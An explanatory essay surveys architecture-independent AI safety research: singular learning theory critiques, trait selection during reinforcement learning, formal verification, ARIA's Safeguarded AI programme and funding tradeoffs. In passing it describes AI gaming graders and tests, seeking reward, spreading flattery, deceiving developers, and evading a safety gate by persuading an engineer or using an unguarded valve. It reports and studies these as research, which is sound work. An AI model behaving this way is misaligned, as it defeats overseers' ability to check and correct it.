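A polynomial of degree 500,000 can fit 50,000 data points in infinitely many ways, most of which are useless between the points. Yet a neural network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, usually classifies new digits well. Some expositions of singular learning theory seemed to explain this by arguing that a low λ means few effective parameters, that few effective parameters mean a simple function, and that simple functions generalise. Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) rejects the link between a low λ and a simple function.

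Skalse's counterexample is a learner with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

The learner's only training example is f(1) = 1. Both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit, and the constant is the more natural guess. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lower λ because its parameters can vary in more ways without changing the function. For instance, θ₁₁ can double while θ₁₂ halves. This learner satisfies the theory's assumptions but would tend to learn the more complicated function.

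The example doesn't quite work as stated. To compute exactly x⁴, the first four coefficients must be 0 and the last must be 1, which makes five conditions. The constant function also imposes five conditions. Each condition adds 1/2 to λ, so λ is 5/2 for both functions.

A model with one parameter makes Skalse's point more cleanly:

f(x) = (1 + t³)x²

At t = 0 this computes x². Small changes in t hardly matter there, because the squared error grows like t⁶, so λ = 1/6. At t = −1 it computes 0, and the squared error grows like (t + 1)², so λ = 1/2. The zero function is simpler than x² by any ordinary standard, but its λ is higher.

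Skalse concludes that two things determine how a Bayesian learner generalises: its prior (the probabilities it starts with) and its *parameter-function map* (the rule that turns parameter settings into behaviour). The theory's main theorems specify neither. Changing the architecture changes the map, so Skalse expects different types of network to generalise differently, and thinks these differences could affect how likely a given kind of training is to produce goal-directed behaviour.

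Skalse attributes neural networks' ability to generalise to the way their maps from parameters to functions strongly favour simple functions. A randomly chosen parameter setting computes a function f with probability roughly 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f. On this account, gradient descent behaves much like drawing at random from the settings that fit the data.

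Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at Timaeus, replied in the comments on Skalse's post that he doubted the details of the polynomial example but agreed that some model would behave as Skalse described. Murfet thought this did not contradict the theory, because λ measures how hard it is, within a particular model, to improve a setting that is already almost right, and was never meant to measure how simple a function is in itself.

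Murfet also distinguished the question of how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering the first, but conceded that it is far from answering the second and that some expository writing had given readers the wrong impression. Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism. Both expected the theory to be more useful for understanding abrupt changes during training.

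In ordinary networks, a lower λ may still correspond to a simpler function. Another commenter imagined data generated by a network with three neurons and a learner with four. The spare neuron gives the learner extra ways to change its parameters without changing its output, so a function that needs fewer neurons has a lower λ. Skalse thinks this connection probably holds for neural networks but does not follow from the theorems alone. Researchers would have to establish it separately for an unfamiliar architecture before using λ to predict how a system generalises.

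### How much data is enough?

Dmitry Vaintrob accepts that singular learning theory is right when the amount of data grows without limit and the model stays the same size, but argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that real networks are nowhere near that limit. They have a very large number of parameters, and in the worst case the amount of data needed to guarantee the theory's predictions grows exponentially with something like the parameter count.

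Small imperfections matter too. Suppose the loss is not exactly (u + v)² but

(u + v)² + 0.000001(u − v)²

With unlimited data, both parameters matter and λ is 1 instead of 1/2. With far fewer than a million examples, the extra term has almost no effect and the model behaves as if λ were still 1/2. The limit gives the wrong λ for the amount of data the learner has. Vaintrob points out that exact degeneracy disappears under almost any small change to the loss, while the near-degeneracy that researchers measure in practice does not.

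One of Vaintrob's examples is approximating a large table of weights by the product of two smaller ones. How good the approximation can be depends on the table's singular values, which measure how much each independent pattern contributes to it. Singular learning theory makes a useful prediction if some of these values are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In real networks, most of them fall gradually, with the i-th value roughly proportional to i^(−α) for α between 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 0.4, the 1,000th value is about 6 percent of the first, and the 1,001st is almost the same size as the 1,000th, so there is no natural place to divide the large values from the negligible ones. Vaintrob finds that the theory then gets even the general shape of the free energy wrong.

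In the other example, networks learn to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. A different approximation, which describes the typical behaviour of many neurons, predicts the results well. Its leading term does not come from the neighbourhood of any single solution.

Murfet thinks experiments have to settle whether the large-data formula is useful, and reported that it had worked surprisingly well with fairly little data in some toy models. Vaintrob admires Timaeus's experiments but thinks they support a broader approach borrowed from the physics of heat, in which measurements such as susceptibilities can be informative even where Watanabe's formula fails. Researchers could then try the same measurements on a new architecture, but with less theory to help interpret the results.

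### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, first set out in 2018, starts from the guarantee a safe learner should satisfy rather than from the networks people already train. Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of agents and alignment methods with proven bounds on regret.

Most such proofs assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. A real agent cannot meet this condition, because the world is more complicated than anything the agent can represent, and includes the agent itself. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* to deal with this. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible observation, whereas an infra-Bayesian one can be a set C of probability distributions. The agent chooses the policy π that does best in the worst case:

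maximise over π: min over μ in C of E[utility | π, μ]

Suppose an agent must guess a sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the others follow a pattern too complex for it to model. The agent can use a hypothesis that fixes the predictable bits at 0 and allows any values for the others. If it guesses 0 for the predictable bits and tosses a coin for the rest, it can expect to get three quarters of the bits right, whatever the hidden pattern is.

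Irreversible mistakes are another obstacle, because an agent that learns by trial and error may make one before it has learned not to. This rules out any general guarantee of low regret. In Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent can hand a decision to a human adviser when it is unsure. Low regret is then provable if the adviser avoids irreversible mistakes and certain other conditions hold.

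These results aren't specific to neural networks, so a change of architecture wouldn't invalidate them. But to apply them, a developer would have to build a system that provably meets the guarantee, or show that some practical kind of network already does.

### Which traits does training spread?

Another line of research gives up on describing the whole of learning and follows single traits, such as flattery, through reinforcement learning. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that an equation from evolutionary biology applies. Let s be a response's score for some trait, and let ω be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait then changes by

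ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when responses with more of the trait become more likely. For example, suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step makes each of them 1.1 times as likely and every other answer 0.9 times as likely. The share of flattering answers rises to 55 percent, and the covariance is 0.05.

A trait can spread without being rewarded if it tends to occur in rewarded responses. Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each came with a suggested answer, and they rewarded only correct answers. Versions trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test.

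The equation holds for any system that assigns probabilities to its possible outputs, whatever its internal design. However, it describes change rather than predicting it, because the team needed the updated model to calculate ω. It also can't explain how a new behaviour first appears, since training cannot select a response that the model never produces.

Forecasting requires a rule for how rewards change the probabilities. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses one in which reward rises in proportion to how much the scores vary among a model's attempts at the same task, since training has nothing to select if every attempt scores the same. The developers fitted one constant on a single run, then predicted the reward gains in 318 training runs from the models as they stood before reinforcement learning. The predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79. Reward gains should be easier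 to predict than side effects.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, studies the side effects of training that matter most for safety. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can find and remove the pressures behind misaligned traits. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

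The reasoning doesn't depend on the architecture. If training covers 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one of them gets reinforced only there, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced on all 100. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first.

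Evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and the later versions were more inclined to do what the grader rewarded. vigji (2026) tried to replicate this in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* using Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The two models differ in many ways besides the variety of their training, so the null result doesn't refute the prediction. A direct test would train copies of one model on different numbers of environments with the same amount of computing, then repeat the comparison on a model with another architecture.

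## Can safety be specified and proved without knowing how the AI works inside?

Theories of learning try to predict what kind of system training will produce. If we only need the system's output to be right, we can check the output without answering that question. This works best in mathematics.

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A user states a theorem and supplies a proof, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The result is the same whether the proof came from a mathematician, a transformer or a machine of unknown design. A proof is also far easier to check than to find, and a simple checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. People can therefore rely on a proof without understanding or trusting whatever wrote it.

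AI systems now write such proofs for famous problems. In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers based on an internal model's work on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, along with a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The conjecture states that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary sphere under continuous stretching also matches it under smooth changes. According to a public build report, Lean accepted the proof that a counterexample exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the papers go further than the checked theorem, for example by stating that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

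Lean checks whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem is the one people meant to prove. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) therefore lists "does the formal statement match the conjecture?" as a separate question from whether the proof passes the checker. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents helped translate Perelman's proof of the original, three-dimensional conjecture into Lean. Mathematicians prepared an outline and wrote exact statements of the milestones, which let many agents work in parallel. Perelman's papers run to fewer than 70 pages, and a later book needed more than 500 to fill in the details. FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) reports that most of the Lean version took half a month.

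Mathematicians can compare a formal statement with definitions they have used for decades, but programmers usually have no such reference. Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts lists, along with a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

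### From proofs to actions

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems that act in the world. The design includes a *written world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. Unlike the learned world model inside an agent, it is a document that people can inspect. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is right. In the version most relevant to unforeseen architectures, nothing the AI produces reaches the world until the verifier approves it, so it does not matter how the AI was built.

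Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Part | A weak version | A middling version | The strongest version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model (levels 0–5) | 1: a black-box simulator learned from data | 3: a model of causes and effects that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
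| Specification (levels 0–7) | 1: human judges follow their intuition | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (levels 0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read |

They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier can stop after a finite time and report how much it has left unchecked. At level 9, it gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure, relative to the world model. ARC's mechanistic estimates would not qualify, because they aim to be accurate on average and come with no such bound. One system can also mix levels, with an exact model of its sensors and a rougher one of the people around it.

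### A gate for a water tank

Suppose an AI controls a tank whose level must never exceed 100. The level is now x. Each minute the AI chooses an action u, the amount of water to add, with negative numbers for draining. Rain adds a disturbance w of at most 2. The written world model is

next level = x + u + w, with w ≤ 2

A gate sits between the AI and the valves, and passes a command only if

u ≤ 98 − x

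The next level is then at most x + (98 − x) + 2 = 100. At a level of 90, for example, the gate passes any command up to 8. The same reasoning applies every minute, so a tank that starts at or below 100 stays there. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller works, so it holds for a language model, a system nobody has thought of yet, or an AI that is trying to make the tank overflow.

The gate also needs a safe action for when it rejects a command. At a level of 100 it passes only commands that drain at least 2 a minute, so the tank needs a drain that can remove that much and a simple backup controller to open it. If the drain could remove only 1 a minute, steady heavy rain would raise the level by 1 a minute whatever the gate did.

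The other assumptions are about the tank and its surroundings. If the sensor reads 3 too low, the gate will let the level reach 103. A designer who knows the sensor can be wrong by 3 can fix this by subtracting the reading from 95 instead of 98. If a storm adds 5 instead of 2, the level can also reach 103. If the AI can open a second valve that the gate does not control, or persuade an engineer to switch the gate off, the proof no longer applies.

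The specification can be wrong too. An AI could keep the level below 100 forever by emptying the tank, but the town that drinks from it would then have no water. If the level must also stay above 20, and leaks can remove up to 2 a minute, the gate must require u ≥ 22 − x as well.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checking the world model while the system runs. If the tank is at 60 and rises by 5 more than the AI's command could cause, nobody is in danger, but the assumed limit on the disturbance is false. The backup controller can then take over before the same error happens at 99. This works only for errors that first appear when they are harmless.

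### Proving things about the network itself

A gate checks each command as it arrives. The alternative is to prove in advance that a neural network will respond correctly to every input in some range. Such a proof requires the network's parameters and a method for following its calculations, so it depends heavily on the architecture.

Most leading tools work with ranges instead of single inputs. Suppose an input lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each copy it, and the network outputs the difference between them. The output is always 0, but a tool that records only each neuron's range, 0 to 1, computes an output range of −1 to 1. Splitting the input range in half and treating each half separately narrows this to between −0.5 and 0.5, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Better tools record how each neuron depends on the input, which gives the exact answer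 here. They must still approximate nonlinear operations, and transformers contain more kinds of these than simpler networks do.

An annual competition shows how far such tools have come. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe tasks that include these:

| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
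| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules about which way to turn |
| Safety certificates for simple control systems | 1,000–4,000 | The system stays safe from every state in a bounded region |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing each colour value by up to 1/255 of its range never changes the label |
| VGG-16, an older image classifier | 138 million | Changing selected pixels never changes the label |

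The largest network in the table, VGG-16, uses simple operations, while the transformers are tiny. Their designers gave them only two or three layers and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. They label only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. Leading language models have many thousands of times as many parameters as any network in the table except VGG-16.

Network size can also affect whether the tool finishes a proof, even within a single architecture. One contributor ran α,β-CROWN, the tool that went on to win the competition, on 60,000 tasks from six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per task. It failed to finish 2,994 tasks (about 5 percent). For one pair of classifiers, widening the network raised the share of unfinished tasks from 6.6 to 14.3 percent. For another pair, which had to withstand larger changes to the image, widening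 made almost no difference. Proved performance was also well below ordinary performance. The narrower classifier in the first pair labelled 83.5 percent of images correctly, but the tool could prove that it would withstand small changes on only 66 percent.

The verifiers also make mistakes. In the competition's main track, an early prototype called Agate gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, the more established NeuralSAT gave 94, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Even a correct tool may assume exact arithmetic while the real network rounds its numbers, which can change the answer in borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean does.

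For advanced AI, the difficulty of specifying safety properties limits verification as much as the size of the networks does. "The label never changes" is an exact condition on a network's outputs, but nobody has an equally exact condition for "never helps anyone build a weapon". Even a tool that could handle a trillion parameters would therefore have no exact statement of that property to prove.

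### Safeguarded AI

The largest test of the wider approach is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. It began in mid-2024 and aimed to run powerful AI under mathematical guarantees in settings such as power grids. ARIA hoped that if this succeeded, governments and companies might agree to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" of this kind.

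The plan had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, specialised AI that could use the tools, and applications. Nine teams received funding in April 2025 to work on applications in areas such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing (University of Oxford, 2025).

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the specialised AI. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work to the tools. It later dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it did so because the programme had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, an assumption that proved false. A gatekeeper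 protects only the people who use it, so it does little about a dangerous model that anyone can reach through an ordinary chat window.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by using AI to produce software, hardware and control systems that come with proofs. It is due to end in late 2027.

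Most of what the programme has produced so far is groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists more than a dozen theory projects that were meant to lead to a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Some are finished, including Kosoy's work on learning theory. SAILS, one of the application teams, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. It is now working with companies to build and test products. None of this work has yet achieved the original goal of a powerful AI running a critical system under a full guarantee.

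### Software that comes with a proof

Software suits this approach better than a power grid does, because a program is already a mathematical object. One precedent from before modern AI is HACMS, a project in which the American defence research agency DARPA put formally verified components, including an operating-system core called seL4, into real vehicles. Ammann reports that these components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even in a helicopter with people on board. The obstacle was the labour of writing proofs, which grew steeply with the size of the system.

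AI could remove this obstacle, but the evidence so far is stronger for writing code than for proving it correct. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biologists, which would take a human engineer between two and 17 weeks, but the program came without a proof. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe made Vibecheck by "vibe coding" (describing what they wanted and letting an AI write the program). It took second place in the 2026 verification competition, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. This is an impressive test result for an AI-written verifier, but nobody has proved that Vibecheck itself is correct.

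ARIA is now funding a more direct trial. It has given £22 million to eight projects that will try to produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including code that runs on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay from ARIA, says the teams will work in eight-week sprints so they can set more ambitious goals as AI improves. Dalrymple's favourite demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections on which power grids and water systems now depend.

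Proofs also have an advantage over tests when an AI writes the code. The AI can pass 50 tests by writing a program that recognises those 50 inputs, but to satisfy a proof checker it must show that its program is correct for every input the specification covers.

### People, biology and harm

The main objection to the wider programme is that nobody can write an adequate model of the things that matter most. Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, since such a model would itself be an AGI. They also note that nobody can tell from physics alone whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells.

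One proposal for handling human behavior is to list everything a person might do and require the specification to hold in every case. This can work for a delivery robot, which can be programmed to stop whenever a pedestrian, moving in any direction at up to an assumed maximum speed, could reach its path. It works much less well for a chatbot, because someone who reads its advice might do almost anything afterwards. Requiring a proof to cover every reaction would rule out nearly every useful answer.

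Harm is just as hard to specify. Suppose a specification for a medical AI limits the share of its patients who die within a month. The AI could meet it by turning away the sickest people. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that measures like this may track harm well in ordinary use and fail once a capable system optimises against them. They suggest using AI to find situations where two proposed specifications conflict, so people can decide which one they meant.

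Another reply is to start with narrow domains. A DNA synthesiser that provably refuses a fixed list of dangerous sequences needs a reliable way to compare sequences, but no theory of disease. It would be useful even if nobody managed the harder version, which must also refuse dangerous sequences that are not on any list.

### When the model is wrong

A valid proof can fail to protect a system if it relies on a flawed model of that system. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out.

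Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a system with a proof covering n steps stays safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The tank's gate makes 525,600 decisions a year. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed chance of a safe year is only 59 percent. If ε is one in a billion, it is 99.95 percent. The guarantee is useful when engineers can measure ε, as they might for a sensor. But ε has to be right for the actions the AI chooses. If the designers forgot about a second valve, an ordinary controller might never touch it, but one trying to cause a flood would look for such an omission.

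They also argue that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least lets regulators and other critics see those assumptions. This is a real advantage, but a real-world trial includes even the forgotten valve, so the two kinds of evidence complement each other.

Their boldest reply is that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This doesn't follow as directly as it seems, because the AI's knowledge might be in a form that nobody can read or audit. An attacker also needs to understand only one route that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every such route.

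AI could help write the models as well as the proofs. Language models can already draft these models as programs, which experts could then audit. But a proof checker cannot detect whether the AI left something important out of the model, by mistake or on purpose. As AI takes over more of the proving, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and part of the programme is meant to help people examine them. She lists as an open question how much AI can help if it is not reliably aligned, and says the programme will keep monitoring whether alignment methods still work after large gains in capability or a change of paradigm.

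## What does generality cost, and when is it worth paying for?

Making a safety method independent of architecture can have three drawbacks. The problem may become harder because researchers can no longer rely on facts about how a particular system works. The conclusion may become weaker because it has to hold for many different systems. The method may also leave out details that determine what a real system does. The table gives rough judgements of these drawbacks for each strategy.

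| Strategy | Extra difficulty | What it can support | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural tests | Low | That a system is dangerous, but rarely that it is safe | Why the system behaves as it does |
| Model-agnostic explanations | Low | A ranking of inputs, often a poor guide to behaviour | What the model does with those inputs |
| Repeatable experiments | Moderate | A finding about each system tested | Systems that nobody has built yet |
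| Worst-case design | Very high: no proposed solution to ELK has survived | Safety in every case the breakers thought of | How likely each failure is |
| Mechanistic estimation | Very high: a trained network with 432 parameters is still too hard | An accurate failure rate, even for rare failures | Very little |
| Coherence and selection theorems | Moderate | What a capable agent must know | What the agent wants |
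| General theories of learning | High | Which solutions training tends to favour | How a given architecture turns parameters into behaviour, as Skalse objected |
| Formal specification | High in narrow domains, very high elsewhere | A proof, if the world model is right | Whatever the world model omits |

The methods that are easy to apply mostly support weak conclusions, and those that would support stronger ones are mostly unfinished. Mechanistic estimation loses little detail, but only because ARC works out a new estimator for each architecture, which makes the method less general.

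Computer scientists know the first drawback of generality well. Suppose a driver has to visit 1,000 towns by the shortest route. If the distances can be any numbers at all, no known efficient algorithm guarantees a route within any fixed multiple of the shortest. If a direct road is never longer than a detour, an old, efficient algorithm guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. One small assumption about roads makes this guarantee possible, and researchers who make no assumptions about architecture give up this kind of help.

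Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training, shows how a general measure can miss detail. Researchers can calculate it for any language model, whatever its design, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using it to set limits on AI development. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

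### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

A well-known mathematical result seems to show that generality must involve a tradeoff. Suppose a function takes one of n inputs and returns one of k outputs, and we have seen its output for m of the inputs. Then kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit these observations, and for any unseen input, exactly 1/k of those functions give each possible output.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example with the whole numbers from 0 to 18. A function turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0. But about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and they are split equally among all 19 answers for 0. One of them is

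f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19

which turns 0 into 9. If every function were equally likely, the observations would reveal nothing about the answer, and every way of guessing would do equally well on average. This is the no-free-lunch theorem.

The same count applies to safety tests. If a model behaves either well or badly on each input, then after any number of clean tests, it behaves badly on the next input in half of the possible patterns of behaviour that fit the results. Nobody can predict a system's behaviour in untested situations without assuming something. A method that doesn't rely on assumptions about architecture has to rely on others, such as how training works or how real inputs resemble test inputs. With a gate that checks each command, designers don't have to predict the AI, but they still have to predict how the water tank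 will respond.

The theorem doesn't imply that a general method must be worse than a specific one. Wolpert, who proved the first versions, treats the assumption that all problems are equally likely as a mathematical tool, not a description of the world (*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, 2020). Under that assumption, a scientist who always picked the theory that had predicted new data worst would do as well as one who always picked the theory that had predicted it best. Nobody works that way, because everyone believes that the normal method works better on real problems. But Wolpert also warns that knowing real problems aren't all equally likely doesn't justify preferring any particular algorithm. That requires an argument that the algorithm suits the problems it will be used on.

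Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which all search algorithms do equally well on average over a set of equally likely problems. Shuffling any problem's outputs among its inputs must always produce another problem in the set. Sets of practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. A map of hills, for example, stops being a plausible landscape if someone shuffles the heights.

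Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems in very different fields tend to be simple, meaning that short programs can describe their data. They reshaped tables about airline delays and advertising clicks into pictures and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalised, even though neighbouring "pixels" had nothing to do with each other. Over the decades, general designs have also replaced specialised ones for images, speech and language. Generality has therefore often worked well in machine learning, but with far more data and computing power than safety theorists have.

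Ebtekar and colleagues also compare every possible predictor with an ideal one that favours short programs and can use all the information already available. They show that another predictor can outperform the ideal one only to the extent that its own code contains extra information about the data. The ideal predictor would need infinite computing power, but the result suggests a useful way to think about safety methods. A method built for transformers has an advantage because it contains information about transformers, and that information helps little if the next system isn't a transformer.

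### A simple model of the choice

Whether generality is worth its cost in a particular case depends roughly on three numbers:

value = chance that the assumptions hold × chance of finishing in time × strength of the result

The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose there is an even chance that the architecture stays the same. A specific method works only if it does, and researchers have a 40 percent chance of finishing that method in time. A general method's assumptions are certain to hold if the architecture stays the same and 90 percent likely to hold if it changes, so they are 95 percent likely to hold overall. But researchers have only a 5 percent chance of finishing the general method. If each result would have a strength of 1, the specific method has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and the general one 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475.

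| Projects funded | Value if the architecture stays | Value if it changes | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specific only | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| General only | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.0475 |
| Both, with independent chances of finishing | 0.43 | 0.045 | 0.2375 |

A funder who could support only one project should choose the specific one unless the general result would be more than four times as strong. If the architecture changes, though, only the general project will have any value.

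Most funders can support more than one project, so they also need to know how much a second project would add. The general project adds 0.0375 to the specific one. A second specific project with the same odds would add 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12, about three times as much, if its success were independent of the first's. But two methods built on the same ideas often fail for the same reason. With these figures, the general project is the better addition only if the second specific project has less than a one-in-eight chance of succeeding where the first has failed.

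The model assigns no value to an unfinished project, which often undervalues both kinds. Half an evaluation suite can still catch a dangerous model, and a failed attempt at a theory may show others what not to try. Specific work can also build general skills. A commenter on *So you want to make marginal progress* compared it to choosing hotels for a trip before anyone has picked the city. Most of the hotels will be useless, but the practice makes it easier to choose one later.

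### The dispute over easy problems

The calculation assumes that people choose projects for their value. John Wentworth, who proposed the search for selection theorems, thinks most alignment researchers choose projects because they are easy to make progress on. His "postmortem" of the field, *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), compares these researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

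Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on Eliciting Latent Knowledge, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. He gets some small results, feels he is making progress, and keeps his funding. If this happens many times, the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not his problem matters. Wentworth also thinks people flinch from hard problems. A researcher may wonder how to detect sensor tampering without relying on the sensors, see no way to begin, and find a plausible excuse to return to an easier version of the problem.

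This is a believable account of how a bias could arise, but it doesn't show how large the bias is. Wentworth assumes that the field mostly works on the wrong problems, and acknowledges that the easy problems could happen to be the right ones under the same selection process.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disputes the assumption that a field must have one big central problem. In the comments on *So you want to make marginal progress*, he argues that most progress in many fields comes from small improvements that combine easily. One person can improve a language model's training data while others work on its attention mechanism or its optimiser. The gains roughly multiply, so ten separate improvements of 10 percent make a system about 2.6 times as good. Even a new architecture can reuse many of the old parts, as Mamba did.

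Wentworth replied that deep learning can advance this way only because someone has already solved its central problem, while alignment's central problem remains unsolved. He thinks it's obvious that a paradigm change will make much current safety work obsolete before superintelligence arrives. Greenblatt thinks the current paradigm could last until AIs can replace human researchers at everything. Current methods would then need to work only until people could safely hand the problem over to AIs. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how long today's research needs to stay useful.

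Robotics, as a mechanical engineer in the same discussion described it, fits neither picture. At any given time, one or two large problems hold the field back. Gearboxes were once among them, then motors and processor delays, and now vision and batteries. Once engineers solve such a problem well enough, work on it becomes routine improvement.

Another commenter argued that if there is a 65 percent chance that the driver will take a particular road, planning for that road may be better than looking for something useful on every road. Wentworth agreed, provided that people know enough to estimate the probability, a condition that also applied to Christiano's 1/*p* argument. He thinks the hard case is when nobody can even list the roads.

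The 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* doubts the general approach and expects aligned systems to come from experiments and intuition, because "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical". That record is a good reason to think theory is unlikely to succeed before experiments do. But it comes from work on making systems more capable, where failed experiments do little harm and are easy to spot. A failed alignment experiment may be harder to spot, because a model that deceives its developers may look like a success.

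### A backup that fails for different reasons

In his 2026 case for theoretical work, Christiano worries that present methods could all fail together, even without a change of architecture. Every attempt to influence how models generalise would fail if the models gamed their training, and monitoring and control would fail once overseers could not recognise a harmful action. Better detection would reveal the problem but would not provide a way to fix it.

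In the simple model, further projects of these kinds may have little chance of succeeding where the first ones failed. A method that explains the network's computation could still work, so it might be valuable even if future AIs are ordinary transformers. If the programme has Christiano's odds of about 10 percent, and present methods fail in about a quarter of cases, it would succeed where it is needed in roughly 2.5 percent of all cases. That is still a large share for a single project.

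He also argues that researchers can't put this work off until the old methods fail, because he expects that a crisis would give them months or years, not decades, and that emergencies would take up most of their attention. Still, he now thinks the large majority of alignment research should try to understand existing systems scientifically, with a little effort reserved for the most promising new methods.

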